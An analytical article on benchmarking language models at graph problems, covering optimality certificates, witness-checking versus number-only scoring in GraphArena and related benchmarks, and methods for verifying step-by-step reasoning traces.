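Flow and cut are an example of duality, which pairs a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem. Every feasible solution to one problem limits the value of the other. If a feasible solution to one has the same value as a feasible solution to the other, both are optimal.

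#### A cover for a matching

In NLGraph's matching task, the model assigns applicants to jobs they want. In a constructed example, applicants P and Q want only job 1, while R wants jobs 1, 2 and 3. Assigning P to job 1 and R to job 2 makes two pairs. The certificate that two is the maximum is a vertex cover consisting of job 1 and applicant R. Each of the five edges between an applicant and a wanted job includes job 1 or R, so every pair in an assignment does too. Two pairs can't share an applicant or a job, so there can be at most two pairs.

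Mehlhorn gives the general argument in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*. Each edge of a matching has an end in the cover, and no two of these edges share an end, so the cover has at least as many nodes as the matching has edges. In bipartite graphs, there is always a cover with exactly as many nodes as a maximum matching has edges.

This fails in other graphs. In a triangle, a matching can have only one edge, but a vertex cover needs two nodes. McConnell and colleagues use a more general certificate, from work by Jack Edmonds in 1965, which gives each node a whole-number label. Every edge must either have an end labelled 1 or join two nodes with the same label of 2 or more. If *n*<sub>i</sub> nodes have the label *i*, a matching has at most

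*n*<sub>1</sub> + ⌊*n*<sub>2</sub>/2⌋ + ⌊*n*<sub>3</sub>/2⌋ + …

edges, where the half brackets mean rounding down. Labelling all three corners of a triangle 2 gives ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, which proves that a matching of one edge is the largest possible.

#### Labels for a shortest path

For shortest paths, the certificate gives each node a number meant to be its distance from the start. The start's number must be 0, and the numbers at the two ends of an edge may differ by at most the edge's weight. In the weighted version of the six-node graph, AD and DF have weight 4 and all other edges have weight 1. The numbers A = 0, B = 1, C = 1, D = 2, E = 2 and F = 3 meet these conditions on all ten edges.

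Along any path, each step raises the label by at most the weight of that step. Any path from A, labelled 0, to F, labelled 3, therefore has a total weight of at least 3. A–C–E–F has exactly that weight, so it is a shortest path. The checker needs ten comparisons for the labels and three additions for the path, without searching for other routes.

#### Harder problems

For NP-complete tasks, a certificate of this kind may exist for one graph and not for another. The solved example in GraphArena's travelling-salesman prompt has one. The task is to visit four airports (VPY, AAE, BGA and YWB), and the route VPY–AAE–YWB–BGA–VPY is 37,125 km long. Any round trip must use two of the links at VPY, and the two shortest add up to 22,743 km. The rest of the trip has to connect the other three airports, which takes at least 14,382 km. These minimums add up to 37,125 km, so the route is optimal.

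This argument doesn't always establish the exact minimum. McConnell and colleagues show a small network where the shortest round trip has length 10, but even a refined version of the argument only proves that the length is at least 9. A grader with only that evidence couldn't rule out a round trip of length 9.

Cliques have the same difficulty. If four colours are enough to colour a graph so that nodes sharing an edge always differ, the graph has no clique of five, because all five members would need different colours. The six-node example graph can be coloured this way, with A and E in one colour, B and F in a second, C in a third and D in a fourth. This proves that ABCD is a largest clique. However, the largest clique in a ring of five nodes has two members, but the ring needs three colours, so a colouring cannot rule out a clique of three.

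#### Proofs for "yes" and "no"

Some yes/no questions have a short proof for either answer. For a bipartite graph, McConnell and colleagues use the two groups of nodes as the proof. For any other graph, they use a cycle with an odd number of edges, because the nodes along it can't alternate between two groups. The triangle ABC proves that the six-node graph isn't bipartite. GraphWiz's bipartite task could require this evidence instead of a one-word answer.

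Nobody knows how to give a short proof for every graph that has no Hamilton path, so a scorer has to check a "no" answer against an exact search. A correct "no" can therefore pass even if the argument for it is false. GraphArena avoids this problem by having no yes/no tasks.

#### Who should supply the certificate

Models tested on GraphArena don't have to prove that their answers are optimal, because the designers have already computed the optimum. The designers could publish a certificate of optimality with each stored answer where a short one exists, so others could check the answer without trusting the solver. Such certificates would have helped with unreliable gold answers like those Hu and colleagues found.

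Alternatively, a benchmark could ask the model for both the flow and the cut. The grader would then need no gold answer, and the score would also reflect whether the model could show that its flow was the largest possible. This task is harder, and a model might find the largest flow but not the cut. Scoring the two parts separately would still give it credit for the flow.

### Errors in reading and checking answers

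Extraction can fail even when the model has solved the problem. Tang and colleagues report that missing responses were below 1% in most cases, but their averages imply much higher rates in some. On large NP-complete problems, the feasible and hallucinatory responses of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72b add up to only 63.5%, so the other 36.5% must be missing. Missing responses count against accuracy just as wrong ones do, although some may contain a good solution in the wrong format.

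Variant spellings of names can also cause errors. One sample clique problem in GraphArena lists "Manfred Schmidt-Schauss" and "Manfred Schmidt-Schauß" as two authors, probably because DBLP has two spellings for one person. A correct answer must include both. A checker that treated "ß" and "ss" as the same would reject that answer for repeating a name, and a model that standardized the spelling could leave out a node.

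Snorkel AI's *SnorkelGraph*, a benchmark of 200 graph problems that the company has since archived, uses GPT-4o to extract the final answer and put it into a standard form. A program then checks that answer against the graph. This should handle more formats than a regular expression can, but GPT-4o might drop a wrong node or add a missing one while rewriting the list. A simple safeguard would be to check that the rewritten list contains the same nodes as the original answer.

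The limit on response length also affects how many answers can be extracted. Grok 4 scored 61% on SnorkelGraph with a limit of 16,384 tokens and 69.5% with a limit of 65,536. Snorkel AI notes that the model often failed to reach a final answer with the lower limit.

#### Several right answers

SnorkelGraph's sample problem, like NLGraph's topological sorts, can have more than one right answer. It asks for the smallest vertex cover of a graph with nodes 0 to 14. Node 0 shares edges with nodes 1 to 4, and node 2 also shares edges with nodes 1, 3, 5, 14 and 7 to 11. The other edges are 3–13, 4–6, 4–12 and loops joining nodes 0, 2 and 8 to themselves.

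Nodes 0, 2 and 8 have loops, so they must be in the cover. Node 4 covers 4–6 and 4–12, and either 3 or 13 covers the edge between them. The sets {0, 2, 3, 4, 8} and {0, 2, 4, 8, 13} are therefore both covers of five nodes. No cover can be smaller, because the edges 0–0, 2–2, 8–8, 3–13 and 4–6 share no nodes, so a different node must cover each one.

Snorkel AI allows for such ties with sets of acceptable answers. Storing every optimal solution works for this graph, but the number of solutions can grow quickly. In a graph of 20 separate edges, a smallest cover takes one end of each edge, so there are 2<sup>20</sup> smallest covers, or about a million. A grader can avoid listing these covers by checking the submitted set against the edges.

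The loops also show why the checker and the prompt must agree on the rules. A checker that ignored loops would accept {0, 2, 3, 4}, which covers every edge except 8–8, so its optimum would be 4 instead of 5. If the solver kept the loops but the feasibility test ignored them, the four-node set would appear to beat the optimum.

GraphGym, the benchmark in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tries to avoid tasks with more than one correct answer. A language model rates the uniqueness of each task's answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers remove tasks rated below 3. Scripts compare each response with a gold answer using rules for each type of output, such as a set, a list or a number. The filter makes this scoring simpler, but it rules out natural questions such as "find a largest clique" when several cliques tie.

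### When the optimum is too expensive to compute

Exact solving limits graph size more than checking does. Testing a proposed clique of 150 nodes takes only 11,175 lookups, but proving that no larger clique exists may require a very long search. The solver also has to be correct. GraphGym used a language model to write the programs that computed its gold answers, and about 20% of those programs contained errors before humans corrected them.

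Several newer benchmarks still test feasibility but relax the optimality requirement. They cover optimisation more broadly, including many problems that don't involve graphs.

*NP-Engine* (2025) introduces NP-Bench, which has 100 problems for each of ten NP-hard tasks, including finding a short round trip through 45 to 55 cities. It reports the share of feasible solutions and, separately, how good the solutions are compared with those of a heuristic, a fast method that doesn't guarantee the optimum. An infeasible solution scores zero for quality, so a model that matches the heuristic has produced a feasible solution, though not necessarily the best one. *OPT-BENCH* (2025) also includes ten NP problems, and runs a script that checks whether a submitted solution is valid before measuring its quality.

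In *ConstraintBench* (2026), the optimum comes from Gurobi, a commercial solver that can prove its solution is the best. The checker tests the model's solution against every constraint, calculates its value independently, and counts a feasible solution as optimal if its value is within 0.1% of Gurobi's. For a route of 37,125 km, that tolerance would allow an extra 37 km. It would make no difference for a clique of four, since the next size down is three. A tolerance is much safer after a feasibility test than in number-only scoring, because the test has already rejected invalid routes.

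*FrontierOR* (2026) tests programs that language models write to solve large optimisation problems. The checker recalculates the value of each solution, so a program can't gain by reporting a better value than it achieved. If Gurobi can't prove an optimum within the time limit, the benchmark compares programs against the best feasible solution that Gurobi found. A program might beat that solution, and the comparison doesn't show how far either is from the true optimum.

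### Valid answers from a simple rule

Even a perfect checker cannot show how a model found its witness. Tang and colleagues compared the models with greedy algorithms, which take the best-looking option at each step and never undo a choice. For a maximum independent set, a typical greedy rule picks a node with the fewest neighbours, deletes it and its neighbours, and repeats until no nodes are left. On the six-node example graph, this rule first picks F, which removes D and E. It then picks one of A, B and C, which are all connected to one another. The resulting set has two nodes, the maximum for this graph.

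On the 500 small independent-set problems in GraphArena, GPT-4o tied with the greedy algorithm 63.8% of the time, did worse 36.2% of the time and never did better. Only two of the ten models beat the greedy algorithm on any problem, one on 0.4% of them and the other on 0.2%. The most likely explanation is that the greedy algorithm found the optimum on nearly all of these graphs. A model could therefore get most of them right without considering alternatives or establishing that its set was the largest.

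A tie means that a correct answer on these graphs is weak evidence of anything more sophisticated than a greedy method. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o used a greedy method, since two methods can reach sets of the same size. Small travelling-salesman problems were more informative, because GPT-4o found a shorter route than the greedy algorithm on 23.6% of them. Benchmark designers can make the distinction clearer by publishing the greedy algorithm's accuracy, or by reporting results separately for graphs where it fails.

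### GrAlgoBench's return to bare numbers

Requiring a witness has not become standard practice. GrAlgoBench, from *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, appeared in 2026, and three of its researchers had also worked on GraphArena. Yet eight of its nine tasks require only a number, and the ninth requires only the name of a single node. The scorer checks whether the answer exactly matches the text of a fixed gold answer.

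Two of the tasks, maximum clique and diameter, are also in GraphArena, which requires the clique or the path itself as the answer. In GrAlgoBench's sample clique problem, the nodes are 12 Wikipedia articles and the edges are hyperlinks. The prompt instructs the model to identify the largest clique but requires only its size, 3, as the answer. Six sets of three articles are cliques, including "Philippines", "Cool Center" and "David Archuleta". A model that chose "Philippines", "Cool Center" and "Talk show" would also answer 3, although no edge joins "Philippines" and "Talk show".

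The researchers chose this format because it makes scoring uniform. A correct answer in mathematics might be written as 1/3 or in an equivalent form, whereas they say that graph answers have no alternative representations. This is true of the size of a clique, but if the question is which articles form a clique, any of the six in their own sample is a valid answer. For the task whose answer is a node, they break ties by choosing the airport whose code comes last alphabetically.

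GrAlgoBench's pass@k measure makes lucky matches more likely to count. It treats a problem as solved if any of the model's responses, usually eight, is right. If a model that guesses has a 30% chance of matching the number on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight guesses matches is 1 − 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 94%. The benchmark's other measure uses the most common answer, which removes scattered lucky guesses but not a wrong method that keeps giving the right number.

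The researchers studied the models' written reasoning, but their error analysis included only responses with a wrong final answer. A response that named "Talk show" and answered 3 would have counted as correct and been left out.

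## How much number-only scoring can overstate accuracy

If a benchmark records only whether the number was right, nobody can work out how many right numbers came with an invalid clique, path or other witness. GraphArena reports the share of responses whose witness was infeasible. A number-only score could have exceeded the real accuracy by at most that share.

### GraphArena's results from 2024

Tang and colleagues ran ten models from 2024 once on each of the 10,000 problems. The table shows three of them, with results averaged separately over the four polynomial-time tasks, which have fast exact algorithms, and the six NP-complete tasks. "Feasible" covers both correct and suboptimal responses.

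| Model | Tasks | Correct | Feasible | Hallucinatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Polynomial-time, small graphs | 76.9% | 84.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | Polynomial-time, large graphs | 43.5% | 58.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | NP-complete, small graphs | 47.3% | 77.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | NP-complete, large graphs | 6.3% | 53.4% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Polynomial-time, small graphs | 51.4% | 64.2% | 35.0% |
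| DeepSeek-V2 | Polynomial-time, large graphs | 24.7% | 37.9% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | NP-complete, small graphs | 33.7% | 74.1% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | NP-complete, large graphs | 3.1% | 40.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama3-8b | Polynomial-time, small graphs | 28.6% | 45.3% | 53.9% |
| Llama3-8b | Polynomial-time, large graphs | 9.4% | 19.7% | 78.2% |
| Llama3-8b | NP-complete, small graphs | 20.2% | 58.1% | 41.7% |
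| Llama3-8b | NP-complete, large graphs | 1.4% | 31.2% | 68.8% |

Accuracy fell sharply on large graphs, and infeasible witnesses became more common. In the diameter task, GPT-4o's hallucination rate rose from 16% on 5-node graphs to more than 80% on 30-node graphs. Llama3-8b, the smallest of the three models, gave an infeasible witness for 78.2% of the large polynomial-time problems, about twice GPT-4o's rate.

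A single run per model gives fairly precise averages here. The NP-complete tasks include 3,000 small problems in total, so random variation would shift a score near 50% by only about two points. The difference between the two versions of the paper is larger, with Tang and colleagues reporting GPT-4o's accuracy on small NP-complete problems as 40.8% in June 2024 and 47.3% in the February 2025 revision. The table uses the revised figures.

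### From accuracy to a number-only score

Suppose a scorer takes the same responses, computes the size or length of each listed structure, and compares only that number with the optimum. Only hallucinatory responses can gain credit, because correct responses keep the credit they had, suboptimal ones have values that differ from the optimum by definition, and missing ones have no value to compare.

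Let *A* be the accuracy, *H* the hallucination rate and *h* the coincidence rate, which is the share of responses with an infeasible witness whose number is nevertheless right. The number-only score *N* is then

*N* = *A* + *hH*.

Since *h* is between 0 and 1, *N* is between *A* and *A* + *H*. That range is 47.3% to 67.5% for GPT-4o on small NP-complete problems, and 9.4% to 87.6% for Llama3-8b on large polynomial-time problems. The second range is so wide because only about a tenth of Llama3-8b's responses were suboptimal, the kind that number-only scoring reliably rejects.

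Neither end of these ranges is likely. The top would require every infeasible structure to have the right size or length. But if even a modest share have it by chance, number-only scoring can greatly overstate accuracy when *H* is much larger than *A*.

The share of right numbers supported by a valid witness is *A*/(*A* + *hH*). The following table assumes that *h* is 0.25, as an illustration and not an estimate.

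| Model and tasks | Accuracy | Number-only score if *h* = 0.25 | Highest possible number-only score | Right numbers with a valid witness if *h* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, NP-complete, small | 47.3% | 52% | 67.5% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, polynomial-time, large | 43.5% | 53% | 80.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, NP-complete, large | 6.3% | 17% | 49.9% | 37% |
| Llama3-8b, polynomial-time, large | 9.4% | 29% | 87.6% | 32% |

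At the same assumed rate, most of GPT-4o's right numbers on small NP-complete problems would still have a valid witness, but on large ones most would lack one. Invalid witnesses account for at least half of the right numbers once the coincidence rate *h* reaches *A*/*H*, which is only 0.14 for GPT-4o on large NP-complete problems.

#### A change in the ranking

Number-only scoring can also change which model looks better. *NPG-Muse* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy and feasibility for three individual GraphArena tasks. On large clique problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly better than Llama3-70B. It found a largest clique 19.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for Llama3-70B, and a valid clique of any size 79.8% of the time, compared with 16.4%.

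If a quarter of the infeasible answers from each model had the right size, Claude would score about 24% and Llama3-70B about 32%. Llama3-70B would overtake Claude once this coincidence rate passed about 13%. The calculation counts unreadable answers as infeasible, and the two models may well have different coincidence rates. Still, it shows that number-only scoring raises some scores more than others, with the largest gains where models often give invalid structures and rarely give valid but suboptimal ones.

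#### When the model states its own number

The formula assumes that the scorer computes the number from the witness, for example by counting the nodes in the list. If the model also states a number, it may differ from the computed one. In the six-node example graph, a scorer that read only the stated size would accept ABC described as a clique of four and reject ABCD described as a clique of five. If such mismatches are common, *N* can fall below *A* or above *A* + *H*.

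### The unknown coincidence rate

Nobody appears to have published *h* for GraphArena. Tang and colleagues report the hallucination rate but not how many hallucinatory responses had the right number, and Wang, Chen and colleagues don't report that count either. The clique example with Llama3-8b shows that *h* is above zero, but one example chosen as an illustration can't show how large *h* is.

The estimate from school-style mathematics, that about 8% of one model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning, can't be used for *h* because it is a share of the *correct* answers, while *h* is a share of the *invalid* witnesses. The estimate also concerns written reasoning in a different subject.

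Anyone with the original responses could compute *h* fairly easily by running the checker, keeping the hallucinatory responses, and counting how many of the listed structures had the optimal value. Tang and colleagues wrote that they had documented all responses for public reference. GPT-4o alone gave about 600 hallucinatory responses on the small NP-complete problems, enough to estimate its coincidence rate there to within about four percentage points.

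#### Differences between tasks

A single average would hide large differences. Small whole numbers match by chance more often than long sums do, and the kind of mistake also matters. Swapping one member of a largest clique for an outsider leaves the size correct, while adding an outsider makes it too large. No clique is bigger than the largest one, so a model that overestimates the size always gives both an infeasible witness and a wrong number.

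In some tasks, a wrong list has the right length only if it contains two mistakes that offset each other. In the component task, a list with two nodes from the same component has the right length only if it also leaves out another component. A list of common neighbours that includes a wrong author has the right length only if it also leaves out a correct one.

In the travelling salesman task, *h* should be close to zero because the distances are long. NPG-Muse-7B, a smaller model that Wang, Chen and colleagues trained, gave an infeasible route or none at all for 38% of the large problems. Number-only scoring would probably have accepted very few of those. The same model gave no valid clique for only 17.8% of the large clique problems, but many more of those answers could have had the right size.

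The overall coincidence rate depends most on the tasks where infeasible witnesses are common. Tang and colleagues found notably low feasibility on diameter, maximum common subgraph and minimum vertex cover. All three have small whole-number values, so the overall *h* may be higher than a simple average over the ten tasks.

Number-only benchmarks provide some evidence for the low end. If a model scores zero, none of its wrong attempts reached the right number. In *GrAlgoBench*'s spanning-tree task, models must give the total weight of a minimum spanning tree. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini all scored zero on this task for graphs of 121 to 160 nodes when they worked without code, even though they had several attempts at each problem and a single match would have counted. Some responses may not have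 contained an answer, but the result fits the expectation that long sums rarely match by accident.

### Missing responses and different prompts

The formula gives no credit for missing responses, which make up about a third of Qwen2.5-72b's responses on large NP-complete problems. A number-only scorer might find a right number in a response where GraphArena's program found no usable list, so *N* could exceed *A* + *H* by up to the share of missing responses.

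The hallucination rate can also fall because more responses are missing. Tang and colleagues report that having models write and run code reduced hallucination. On large polynomial-time problems, the rate was 61.1% for DeepSeek-V2 and 31.4% for the version that wrote code. But the share of feasible answers rose only from 37.9% to 44.6%, which means the share of missing responses rose from 1% to 24%. Most of the drop in hallucination therefore came from programs that produced no usable answer instead of an invalid one.

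Even with an exact value of *h*, we could only calculate how the *same* responses would score under a different rule. A benchmark that asks only for the number uses a different prompt, which may change how the model works on the problem. A model that has to list a clique might stop at a safe answer of three nodes, as GPT-4o did in the example with five authors, but guess four if asked only for the size. Its response would change from suboptimal to right without any improvement in its reasoning, and the formula doesn't account for this.

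Having to show the path could instead lead a model to get more numbers right, because writing it out may help the model keep track of the edges. GraphQA's mixed results for node degrees and neighbour lists suggest that the effect isn't simple.

Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a model the same graphs with both prompts. They could use the results from the witness prompt to calculate *A*, *H* and *h*, and from these predict the number-only score. Apart from random variation, any difference between the predicted score and the actual score on the number-only prompt would be due to the prompt.

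### Scores of newer models

The 2024 results are well out of date because reasoning models had become much better at finding valid structures on small graphs by 2025. Wang, Chen and colleagues, whose team includes all four people who wrote GraphArena, tested several models on GraphArena's travelling salesman, edit-distance and clique tasks. They checked the structures the models listed, as GraphArena does. The table shows averages across the three tasks.

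| Model | Small graphs, correct | Small graphs, feasible | Large graphs, correct | Large graphs, feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 92.7% | 6.1% | 85.3% |
| QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model | 85.3% | 98.7% | 26.5% | 89.5% |
| NPG-Muse-7B, trained on small problems of these types | 86.7% | 98.1% | 28.1% | 78.4% |

Number-only scoring could add at most 1.3 points to QwQ-32B's accuracy on small graphs, because almost all its witnesses were feasible. On large graphs, it could add up to 10.5 points to the model's average accuracy and up to 25.4 points to its accuracy on cliques. QwQ-32B's answers for cliques in large graphs were correct 64.6% of the time and feasible 74.6% of the time, so its number-only score would have been 90.0% if every infeasible answer had still given the right number. Better models reduce the possible overstatement on easy graphs, but it can return when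 the graphs get larger.

Code makes a bigger difference. Hu and colleagues tested their code-writing method with GPT-4o-mini on nine of GraphArena's ten tasks, leaving out edit distance. Average accuracy was 99.6% on small graphs and 95.4% on large ones, compared with 53.5% and 16.6% when the same model reasoned in text. A score can't exceed 100%, so number-only scoring could overstate the results with code by at most 0.4 points on small graphs and 4.6 on large ones. The only weak result was 68.6%, for maximum common subgraph on large graphs.

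These results are far better than those from Tang and colleagues' own test of code, in which GPT-4o solved only 7.9% of the large NP-complete problems. Hu and colleagues split the work into steps, one of which wrote a program to extract the graph from the text, and reused the code for problems of the same type. According to *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), many classical graph tasks may now be close to saturated for models that write code, because Python libraries already contain the algorithms.

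SnorkelGraph is probably the best published evidence on newer models working in text from a test that checks structures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leads Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard with 84.5%, followed by Grok 4 Fast Reasoning and o4-mini with 75% each. The test has only 200 problems, so the leading score has a margin of error of about five points. The leaderboard doesn't separate infeasible answers from suboptimal ones, so it gives no value for *H*. It also has no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, though both appear on Snorkel AI's newer benchmarks for other kinds of work.

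More recent graph tests have often returned to scoring final answers. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on networks of scientific papers hidden in long texts. One task is to decide whether a chain of citations connects two papers. When the chain had 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than random guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Many of their correct answers on unconnected pairs are therefore weak evidence that they searched the network.

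In another task, models had to count the papers reachable from a given one. Four of the eight models got every count wrong, so lucky matches could not have raised their scores. The other four got some counts right, but the scores don't show whether they found the right papers.

*GraphNIAH* could check the connecting paths without much extra work. Tran and Saparov build each connected group of papers as a tree, so two connected papers have exactly one path between them. A prompt could ask for that path whenever the answer is "yes", and the scorer would need to store only one correct path per question.

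## Checking the reasoning steps

A witness check like the one Tang and colleagues use would accept A–D–F as the shortest path from A to F in the six-node example graph, even if the model made mistakes while searching for it.

Breadth-first search is a standard way to find a path with the fewest edges. It explores a graph outwards from the start and keeps a queue of nodes to visit. At each step it removes the first node from the queue, adds that node's unseen neighbours to the end, and records which node it reached them from. The table shows a correct search from A next to a constructed search with one error.

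| Step | Node removed | Correct search adds | Queue afterwards | Faulty search adds | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D | B, C, D | B, C, D | B, C, D |
| 2 | B | Nothing | C, D | E | C, D, E |
| 3 | C | E | D, E | Nothing | D, E |
| 4 | D | F | E, F | F | E, F |

In step 2, the faulty search adds E as a neighbour of B, although the graph has no edge BE. In step 3, it skips E, which is already in the queue, and from then on its queue matches the correct search's. Both searches reach D from A and F from D, so both give A–D–F. The only trace of the error is a record that E came from B. If the question had asked for a path to E, the faulty search would have given A–B–E, which a witness check would reject.

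Researchers look for reasoning errors by comparing a model's steps with a record of an algorithm's steps, testing each statement with a program, or having a person or another model judge the steps.

### Comparing steps with an algorithm's record

The CLRS benchmark, from *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), contains step-by-step records of 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Its designers kept these records as close as possible to the textbook's descriptions. In 2024, two groups turned the records into text benchmarks for language models, CLRS-Text and MAGMA, but only MAGMA scores the steps.

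In *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), the model receives a problem and has to write the intermediate states as well as the result. To sort the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, for example, it should write 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, and so on. A full record would be too long for many models to read, especially for graphs, so CLRS-Text prints only the variable that eventually becomes the answer. The scorer compares only the last list in the response with the stored one, so a model could write a wrong intermediate list and still get full marks.

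CLRS-Text trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on all 30 algorithms. The model did poorly on problems larger than those it had trained on. The scores cover only the final lists, so they don't show whether the model went wrong early in the procedure or at the end.

In MAGMA, from *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?*, the model has to give an algorithm's current state at each step, such as the distances known so far, and the scorer requires an exact match. The benchmark covers breadth-first and depth-first search, two shortest-path algorithms and one for minimum spanning trees, on random graphs of 5 to 50 nodes. In one published example, the edges are 0–1 with weight 8, 0–2 with weight 7 and 2–3 with weight 10. Starting from node 1, Dijkstra's algorithm first finds a distance of 8 to node 0, then 15 to node 2 and 25 to node 3.

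The prompt for each step includes the correct earlier steps, so a mistake doesn't carry over. This makes it easier to see which steps are hard, but a high average score on the steps doesn't mean the model could run the whole algorithm by itself. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 35% of its full runs will have no errors.

Whether a check catches an invented edge also depends on what each step records. In MAGMA's example of breadth-first search, the start node has three neighbours and all three appear in the first answer, so the list seems to grow by a whole layer at a time. If so, the right answers on the six-node graph would be B, C and D, followed by B, C, D, E and F. A model that invented the edge BE could give the same lists. The underlying CLRS data also record the node from which the search reached each node, which would expose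 the error.

MAGMA's tables give indirect evidence that a model can get the final step right after getting the intermediate steps wrong. In depth-first search on five-node graphs, GPT-4o got 0.5% of the intermediate steps right, but 11.2% of all steps when the final one is included. In the paper's example, a four-node graph takes four steps. If a five-node graph takes five, GPT-4o got the final step right about 54% of the time (5 × 11.2 − 4 × 0.5 = 54).

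That gap may not mean that GPT-4o reasoned badly. MAGMA's researchers suspect that some of the models they trained only on final answers gave the final solution when the prompt asked for an intermediate one. GPT-4o may have done the same. Exact-match scoring can't distinguish skipping ahead from making a mistake. The researchers also found that training on intermediate steps made models much better at those steps of depth-first search but somewhat worse at the last one.

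### Replaying the steps with a program

A program can also test the steps against the graph. In the faulty search, it would find that BE is not in the edge list. It could also replay the queue, checking that each removed node was at the front and that each added node was a new neighbour.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this for mazes on a 30 × 30 grid in *Beyond Semantics*. A maze is a graph in which the open squares are nodes and adjacent open squares share an edge. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on mazes, each paired with a valid path and a trace from A*, a search algorithm that favours squares that seem close to the goal. Each entry in the trace either adds a square to the list of squares to explore or marks one as explored.

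Their program replays the trace entry by entry. For instance, it rejects a trace that enters a wall, adds a square that isn't next to the last one explored, or leads to a path different from the model's answer. It doesn't require the shortest path or the most efficient order of exploration.

| Test mazes | Answers with a valid path | Valid paths that also had a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, as in training | 79.9% | 97.7% |
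| Cave-like, as in training | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Traces as long as in training (1,000–3,500 tokens) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| Longer traces (3,500–4,000 tokens) | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| Longest traces (4,000–4,500 tokens) | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The first two rows are for separate models, and the last three are for a third model with a smaller training set. On the longest problems, almost half of the valid paths came after an invalid trace. A scorer that required both a valid path and a valid trace would have given the model 8.4% instead of 16.2%.

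This test is strict because a single bad entry makes the whole trace invalid. Each entry takes five tokens, so a trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 entries. At that length, an error rate of one entry in 1,200 would invalidate nearly half of the traces. The results therefore don't mean that half of the reasoning was wrong. A benchmark could make this clearer by also reporting the share of valid entries and the number of entries before each trace's first error.

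Valmeekam and colleagues also trained the models further with rewards for valid paths, regardless of whether the traces were valid. On the cave-like mazes, the share of valid paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The share of all mazes for which the model produced both also fell, from about 46% to 39%. This decline isn't inevitable, since the model for mazes without loops improved at finding valid paths and kept its traces valid.

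Other small models have shown almost no gap between correct answers and correct reasoning. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), models that learned from shortest-path traces mostly wrote perfect traces when their answers were correct.

#### Whether true steps support the answer

A list of true statements can still fail to prove the answer. The edges AD and DF, for example, don't rule out a direct edge from A to F.

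*Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a way to check the reasoning in logic problems. A theorem prover, a program that tests whether one statement follows from others, first checks each step. It then tests whether the true steps are enough to settle the conclusion. The same kind of check would catch the maximum-flow shortcut described earlier, where the sum is correct but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

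A checker also needs a rule for dead ends. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) reports on models that write proofs for the proof checker Lean and can abandon an attempt and go back. In one test, the models produced 52 valid proofs, one of them after an invalid step in a branch that the model later dropped. A check of the whole trace rejects this response even though the finished proof is valid. If the purpose is to find out whether the answer has a sound argument, checking only the finished proof seems fairer.

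### Right answers and wrong steps in other subjects

The maze results come from small, specially trained models. The closest evidence on general-purpose language models comes from questions about knowledge graphs, where nodes are people, places and other things, and edges are facts about them. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of a question asking who Justin Bieber's brother is. One edge leads from Justin to his father, Jeremy Bieber, and another from Jeremy to his son Jaxon. A model is less likely to guess a name correctly than a small number, but it may remember the name instead of working it out from the edges.

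Nguyen and colleagues had models write one fact per step in a fixed format. For each step, a program searched Freebase, a database of 126 million facts, for the most similar fact and treated the step as false if the match was too weak. It then checked whether the facts formed a chain from the question to the correct answer. The table gives F1 scores for three of the six models on two question sets, CWQ and GrailQA. F1 combines precision and recall, so the scores are only roughly equal to shares of questions.

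| Model | CWQ, answer | CWQ, reasoning | GrailQA, answer | GrailQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

The gap between answers and reasoning averaged 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size. The GrailQA results mostly support this, but on CWQ the largest model, ChatGPT, had a smaller gap than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

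Some of the gap comes from the checker. Two human experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses, and the checker had accepted only 84% of the reasoning they considered sound. When it accepted a response, the experts agreed 95% of the time. If those rates hold for all of ChatGPT's responses, its reasoning score on CWQ should be about 42 instead of 37, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. Nobody made the same comparison for GrailQA, where the reasoning scores are so low that failed matches may be a large part of the reason. Freebase is also incomplete, so the checker can mark a true fact as an error.

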